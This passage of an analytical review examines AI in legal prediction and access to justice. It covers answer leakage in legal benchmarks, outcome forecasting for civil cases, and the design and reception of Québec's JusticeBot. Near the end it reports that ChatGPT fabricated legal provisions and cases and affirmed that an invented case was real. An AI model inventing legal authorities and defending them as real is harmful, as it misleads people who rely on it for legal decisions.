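Newer language models can extract far more from a text than FlauBERT could, including any hints about the answer. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (2026) tested how much of the answer was already in the input of legal test sets built from court registries. A simple keyword search, with no language model, looked for the names of the possible answers in the first 1,500 characters and picked the longest one it found. On one Dutch task it was right 96% of the time, against 50% for always giving the most common answer. On a Polish task it scored 66%, and seven language models scored only one to seven points higher. But on another Dutch task the search found nothing and the models still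 did well, so leaked answers don't explain every high score.

*Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) reports the same fault in two widely used datasets for predicting which statute applies to a case. Some of the case descriptions named the statute. The researchers masked every number in the descriptions because references to articles take so many forms that it is hard to remove only those.

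Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, measured how much such hints matter for predicting outcomes. They studied 33,158 claims from the UK Employment Tribunal, where workers sue employers. The models received a short description of the claim and a machine-written summary of the facts, and had to predict a win, a loss or another outcome. The instructions for the summaries were meant to keep the outcome out, but human readers still found hints of it in about a quarter of the 1,128 test claims.

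The team used macro-averaged F1, so the most common outcome could not dominate the score. A simple classifier based on three-word phrases scored 0.62. The language model DeepSeek v3.1 scored 0.47 without examples and 0.54 with five, while law doctoral students with the same information scored about 0.51. DeepSeek v3.1 is well behind the best models of late 2026, so its low score is weak evidence of what they could do. But a newer model might do better for the wrong reason. Watson and colleagues point out that a language model's training data may include published judgments or commentary on them.

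The researchers then had DeepSeek pick out 200 phrases that seemed to reveal the outcome, such as "claimant failed to". A classifier that used only these phrases scored 0.56. When they removed the phrases and retrained the original classifier, its score fell only from 0.623 to 0.616. Watson and colleagues concluded that models use such hints but can still find useful information without them.

The small drop is encouraging, but the list of phrases was rough. DeepSeek agreed with a law professor on only 53% of the 30 phrases checked. One phrase, "unauthorised deduction from", looks like part of the name of a common claim about unpaid wages, which a worker would know before filing. If the list included harmless phrases, it probably also missed some revealing ones. Removing every hint could therefore cause a larger drop than removing these 200 phrases did.

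A more reliable solution is to use documents written before the outcome. Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* with 102,721 American civil cases. A language model extracted information from each filing, and a model made of many decision trees estimated the chances that the plaintiff would win, lose or settle. The researchers excluded the document that recorded the outcome and everything filed on or after its date. They trained the model on the earliest 80% of cases and tested it on the rest.

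The forecasts were right 61% of the time, compared with 45% for always predicting a settlement. A version with only basic information, such as the area of law and the types of parties, reached 58%. Adding detailed facts, similar past cases, and the records of judges and law firms improved accuracy by three percentage points. The outcomes of similar cases were the most useful information, which somewhat supports the idea that past outcomes can guide people. But the model identified only 40% of the filings from cases that plaintiffs won.

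Forecasts were much more reliable when the model gave a win or a loss a probability above 90%. These were right 95% to 97% of the time, but the model made them for only about one document in twenty. A tool could give forecasts only in these cases. Waiting for more documents would not help much, because among cases of similar length, forecasts did not become more certain as the file grew.

It is hard to say whether Québec's housing cases would be easier or harder to forecast. Property and real estate disputes were among the least predictable in the American data, but cases in state courts and cases between individuals were more predictable than average. Unpaid rent cases are also much more routine than most property litigation.

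Lera and colleagues largely avoid both problems the Québec team identified in 2020. They compare their accuracy with a baseline, report each outcome separately and use only information available at the time. To run the same test on the housing tribunal, researchers would need the claims and evidence people submitted before their hearings, matched to the outcomes. The 2020 and 2021 studies had only the finished decisions.

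## JusticeBot: showing past decisions in place of a prediction

The text models needed a finished decision to work on, which someone with a new dispute does not have. JusticeBot instead asks the user a series of questions about the dispute, shows how judges have answered the same questions in past cases, and ends with legal information, past outcomes and possible next steps. Westermann and Benyekhlef write that the system "never aims to predict the case of the user" or to tell people what to do. They call this augmented intelligence, meaning that the software helps people reach their own judgement.

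### Why the tool does not predict

The authors cite the 2019 study's weak predictions as evidence that new and unique situations are hard to predict accurately. Those predictions were at least a good reason not to offer that model to the public.

Westermann adds practical reasons in the thesis. A prediction model needs many tagged cases to learn from, while a tool that uses cases as examples needs only a few for each question. Even a very accurate model would sometimes be wrong, and its users could act on bad advice.

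There is also a legal reason. In Québec, only lawyers may give opinions on legal matters or draft documents for use in court. Westermann understands the province's bar to hold that an answer counts as legal advice if more than one opinion is possible. Lawyers can disagree about whether a mouldy apartment is in "good habitable condition", so a program that answered this for a particular tenant might break the rule. Whenever a question calls for an opinion, JusticeBot asks the user for theirs. Westermann therefore compares it to a search engine, or to a book that explains the rules.

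This is Westermann's reading of the law, and the distinction is fine. Depending on their answers, some landlords do learn from the tool that they may be able to end a lease.

### A landlord whose tenant often pays late

Under article 1971 of the Civil Code, a landlord can end a lease if the tenant is more than three weeks late with the rent, or is "frequently late" and causes the landlord serious injury. Suppose a tenant has paid this month's rent but was late six times in the past year. The landlord would go through JusticeBot as follows:

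1. The opening screen explains that the tool does not give legal advice. The landlord clicks "I understand" and then selects "landlord" on the next screen.
2. From a list of problems and goals, the landlord picks "My tenant does not pay their rent".
3. The tool asks whether the tenant is late at the moment, and the landlord answers no. A yes would have led to a question about the three-week limit.
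4. The tool asks whether the tenant is frequently late. Under the question are short summaries of up to ten decisions, five for each answer. In one, the judge found that 7 late payments in 12 months were frequent. In another, the judge found that 2 in 3 months were not. The landlord can open the full decisions, but decides that six in a year is close enough to the first case and answers yes.
5. The tool asks whether the lateness caused serious injury. One of the authors' sample summaries describes a landlord who could not cover a month's mortgage payment. This landlord had the same trouble and answers yes.
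6. The analysis screen explains that the landlord may have the right to end the lease, and lists what judges ordered in similar cases. Some ended the lease, while others ordered the tenant to pay on the first of the month in future.
7. The last screen suggests next steps, such as speaking to a lawyer, trying to settle or filing a claim. The landlord can also go back and change an answer to see what difference it makes.

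The outcomes in step 6 are useful because a landlord could not learn from the wording of article 1971 that the tenant might be allowed to stay. Examples can also help with rules that look exact. In an illustration from the thesis, a judge decides that rent 21 days late is not yet "more than three weeks" late, so the landlord has to wait one more day.

### What the user has to judge

The 2019 model was meant to determine whether a tenant's facts met an open-textured term. In JusticeBot, the user makes this judgment. The tool then treats a past case as similar if the judge reached the conclusions the user expects in the new one. It doesn't compare the facts, so a landlord whose tenant paid late six times and one whose tenant paid late eleven times see the same analysis if they give the same answers.

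Westermann and Benyekhlef acknowledge that a user who misjudges a question may end up with inaccurate information. If a judge would not consider six late payments frequent, the landlord in the example reads about a right they do not have and about outcomes in stronger cases. The authors accept this as a deliberate trade-off and add that such a user still benefits from the list of next steps.

Westermann also argues that a tool based only on facts would have similar but hidden weaknesses, because it would assume that users can prove their facts and understand them as a judge would. JusticeBot at least makes these assumptions visible. That is a fair point, but it doesn't show that people answer JusticeBot's questions well. Landlords and tenants have a stake in the answers. Even the law doctoral students in the British employment study found prediction hard, although predicting a whole case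 is harder than judging one question with examples at hand.

The examples could also give a wrong impression of the odds. Experts choose up to five decisions for each answer, however common that answer is, so five on each side doesn't mean the landlord has an even chance. The outcomes on the analysis screen also come from cases that experts picked, and only from those where the judge found the conditions were met. The authors suggest that users consult these outcomes to work out their best alternative to a settlement. The outcomes can show what a judge might order, but estimating how likely each one is would require a representative set of cases.

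The outcomes may also be only loosely related to the user's problem. Westermann gives the example of a tenant with a water leak who sees outcomes from mould cases, because judges assessed both problems under the same rule on peaceable enjoyment.

### How experts build the tool

Legal experts build the questions in JusticeCreator, an editor that requires no programming. They draw a graph with two kinds of block. A criterion block holds a question for the user, such as whether the tenant is frequently late, and a conclusion block explains a legal result, such as the right to end the lease. Arrows for "yes" and "no" connect the blocks. By 2023 the housing tool had 127 criterion blocks and 146 conclusion blocks.

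The experts start with the Civil Code and then read decisions to find out which questions judges consider. Each decision follows only one path through the graph, so they have to combine many decisions to build the whole graph. They prefer ordinary decisions to landmark ones, because they want to show how judges usually apply a rule. The tribunal let the team reuse explanations from its website and checked the content.

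Once the graph is finished, the tool follows it like a flow chart. No machine-learning model decides what a user sees, so the experts can check every possible path in advance. So the tool is predictable, but someone has to write every path by hand.

Machine learning does help the experts find decisions to read. Westermann split the decisions from 2017 to 2020 into about 1.8 million sentences. A neural network converted each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings, even if their wording differs. When an expert selects a question, the program converts the question's title in the same way, finds the 100 closest sentences and suggests the decisions that contain them. For a question about a tenant who is "often" late, it also found decisions that used "frequently".

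The experts still choose which decisions to include, so a bad suggestion wastes some of their reading time but does not mislead the public. Westermann and Benyekhlef found the search useful, but in their 2023 paper they left a full evaluation for later.

The summaries need more care because 80.5% of users read only the summary and not the decision. Law graduate students wrote them by hand. In *Conditional Abstractive Summarization of Court Decisions for Laymen* (2022), Salaün, Troussel and colleagues tested whether a language model could write them. They had 156 examples, each with a JusticeBot question, an answer, a decision and the student's summary. They trained BARThez, a French model, first on 531,564 of the tribunal's decisions to teach it the legal vocabulary, and then on the examples.

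Three of the co-authors rated 48 of the resulting summaries on a scale from 1 to 4. Summaries scored best when the model was given the question and answer along with the decision, averaging 3.62 for language but only 2.97 for how well they reflected the decision and answered the question. The model did well on simple cases of unpaid rent. In harder cases it tended to repeat phrases from similar decisions, even when those phrases contradicted the decision it was summarising. One summary correctly reported that a notice was invalid but attributed a rule about the language of the notice to an article of the Code that contains no such rule.

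A layperson would probably not notice a mistake like that in a well-written summary. Salaün and colleagues concluded that experts still had to check the text, which greatly reduces the work saved. Later language models write much better summaries, but testing should still focus on legal errors in fluent text.

### Use and feedback

JusticeBot opened on 20 July 2021. The laboratory's JusticeBot page gives the year as 2020, but this must be a mistake, since the press covered the launch in July 2021. By 5 May 2023, people had used the tool more than 20,000 times. Almost 90% of users came from the tribunal's website. Over the last 60 days of that period, 65% of users were tenants and 35% were landlords. They most often chose these problems from the list:

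| Tenants | Share | Landlords | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other | 52% | Other | 52% |
| My landlord wants to raise my rent | 17% | My tenant does not pay their rent | 20% |
| My landlord wants to do work on my apartment | 10% | My tenant is late in paying their rent | 7% |
| I would like to leave before the end of the lease | 6% | My tenant has abandoned their apartment | 5% |
| I would like to terminate my lease | 5% | My tenant wants to leave before the end of the lease | 5% |

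More than half of both groups chose "Other", which leads to a message that the tool doesn't cover the problem yet. Westermann's figures for the year to September 2022 are worse, with 6,714 users (67.6%) ending at that message and only 3,210 reaching an analysis. Some of the users who got the message may have had a problem that the tool did cover. For example, a tenant with a cold apartment might not realise that "I would like to terminate my lease" is relevant, although serious heating problems can justify ending a lease.

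By May 2023, 35 people had filled in the survey at the end. Of these, 63% said they had received the information they needed to understand their situation, 66% said they understood the possible next steps well, and 89% said they would recommend the tool.

These answers show that some people found JusticeBot helpful, and they can point the team to problems, but they don't establish what share of all users it helped. There were only 35 answers, fewer than one for every 500 uses. Even in a random sample of that size, the true figure behind the 63% could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 77%. The sample was not random, because people chose whether to answer, and those who gave up early probably never saw the survey. Some users may also have misjudged a question and still felt well informed.

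Other feedback was less positive. Of the 349 star ratings people left on individual pages, only 52.5% were four or five stars. In an earlier round of the survey, 18 of 28 respondents (64.3%) said the past decisions helped them answer the questions, but only 11 (39.3%) found the decisions relevant to their own situation. That is low for the tool's central feature, although the sample was small.

### The argument that information helps

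Westermann and Benyekhlef describe several ways legal information could help people. Knowing the rules can help people follow them and avoid a dispute. People already in a dispute can use past outcomes to negotiate a settlement, or decide to hire a lawyer or file a claim. Westermann and Benyekhlef hope that trust in legal institutions will grow as people resolve more of their problems.

The first part of this argument is plausible, since many Canadians with legal problems take no action because they don't know their rights. But JusticeBot may not reach many of them. Nearly all its users come from the tribunal's website, so they already know that the tribunal exists and might be able to help.

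The authors respond to the large share of "Other" answers by arguing that these users lose very little time, since they spend an average of only 30 seconds on the site. Westermann's more detailed figures suggest a mix-up. In the summer of 2022, users who reached the "not covered" message spent an average of 2 minutes 20 seconds, and the 30-second average was for users who reached neither that message nor an analysis. Two minutes is still a small loss, so the argument mostly holds.

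They also reply that the tool can grow. Users can describe a problem that is missing, which helps the team decide what to add, and they had done so 2,787 times by early 2023. In September 2021, the team added a path about major renovations, and by the following summer it was tenants' most popular choice after "Other". But overall coverage improved slowly, with the share of tenants choosing "Other" falling from 55% in the summer of 2022 to 52% the following spring.

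Benyekhlef and his colleagues present JusticeBot as one contribution to improving access to justice, which they describe as a problem for the whole of society that will need significant investment. Westermann considers it a big success that over half of the early survey respondents understood their situation, because very few might have done so otherwise. But there was no comparison group, and many of these users could have read explanations on the tribunal's website instead. Westermann acknowledges that measuring the effect would require following users over time and comparing them with people who had not used the tool. Such a study could show whether users settle more often or do better at a hearing.

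### JusticeBot and language models

People have continued to use the tool at a steady rate. Al Haider's *AI and A2J webinar series*, an undated report of a talk by Westermann, gives a total of over 35,000 uses. Westermann's Maastricht University staff profile, *Dr Hannes Westermann (H.)*, online in October 2025, gives over 50,000. The second total averages about a thousand uses a month since the launch, though some people will have used the tool more than once.

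Since late 2022, people have also been able to ask a chatbot legal questions. Tan, a doctoral student at the laboratory, compared the two options in *ChatGPT and JusticeBot* (2023), using three invented Québec disputes about unpaid rent, a pest infestation and a dog kept in breach of the lease. ChatGPT handled everyday descriptions well, even with typing errors, and correctly named the housing tribunal. But its answers also included made-up legal provisions and cases. When Tan asked whether one of the cases, *Tan v. Bailey*, was real, ChatGPT still answered that it was, although the citation belonged to a different case, *R. v. Jennings*.

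JusticeBot's information was more accurate and complete, because experts had written it. The tool was less flexible, since a tenant with another pest might not realise that the path for bedbugs could apply. The test was small and informal, and Tan chose the disputes mainly from the area JusticeBot covers. A sample of real users' questions would have included many that JusticeBot can't answer. The test also dates from February and March 2023, so its findings on accuracy do not apply to the language models of late 2026.

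Tan proposed using a language model to understand the user and JusticeBot to supply the checked legal content. Westermann and colleagues had begun work on this. In one design, a tenant types "My apartment is cold" and receives three suggested paths, including one on the landlord's failure to provide heating. This would help people who choose "Other" by mistake, and the experts would still control the legal information.

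Al Haider reports that Westermann has also worked on two other tools for people without lawyers. DALLMA uses a language model to help fill in legal forms. LLMediator suggests friendlier wording when the two sides of a dispute exchange messages online, and can draft a message for a human mediator. The user or mediator decides whether to accept the suggestion, so LLMediator is also an example of augmented intelligence.

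JusticeBot was still open to the public in the summer of 2026, according to the Cyberjustice Laboratory's *LLMediator* (2026), a set of project summaries. Its programmers had built the feature that guides users from a plain-language description to the right path, but had never added it to the public version. They planned to add it that summer, along with an English version and a prototype that would let users find a path by chatting with a language model. The laboratory's JusticeBot page, updated in April 2026, also describes a "JusticeBot+" that accepts dictation and photographs of damage. The project summaries do not list these features, so they may belong to a separate prototype.

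A newer project, MediationAgent, would give software a larger role than JusticeBot does. It would talk to each side of a dispute in turn, look for common ground and draft a proposed agreement. The Cyberjustice Laboratory planned a first prototype with simulated parties for the summer of 2026. Its long-term goals included an empirical study of JusticeBot's effect on access to justice.
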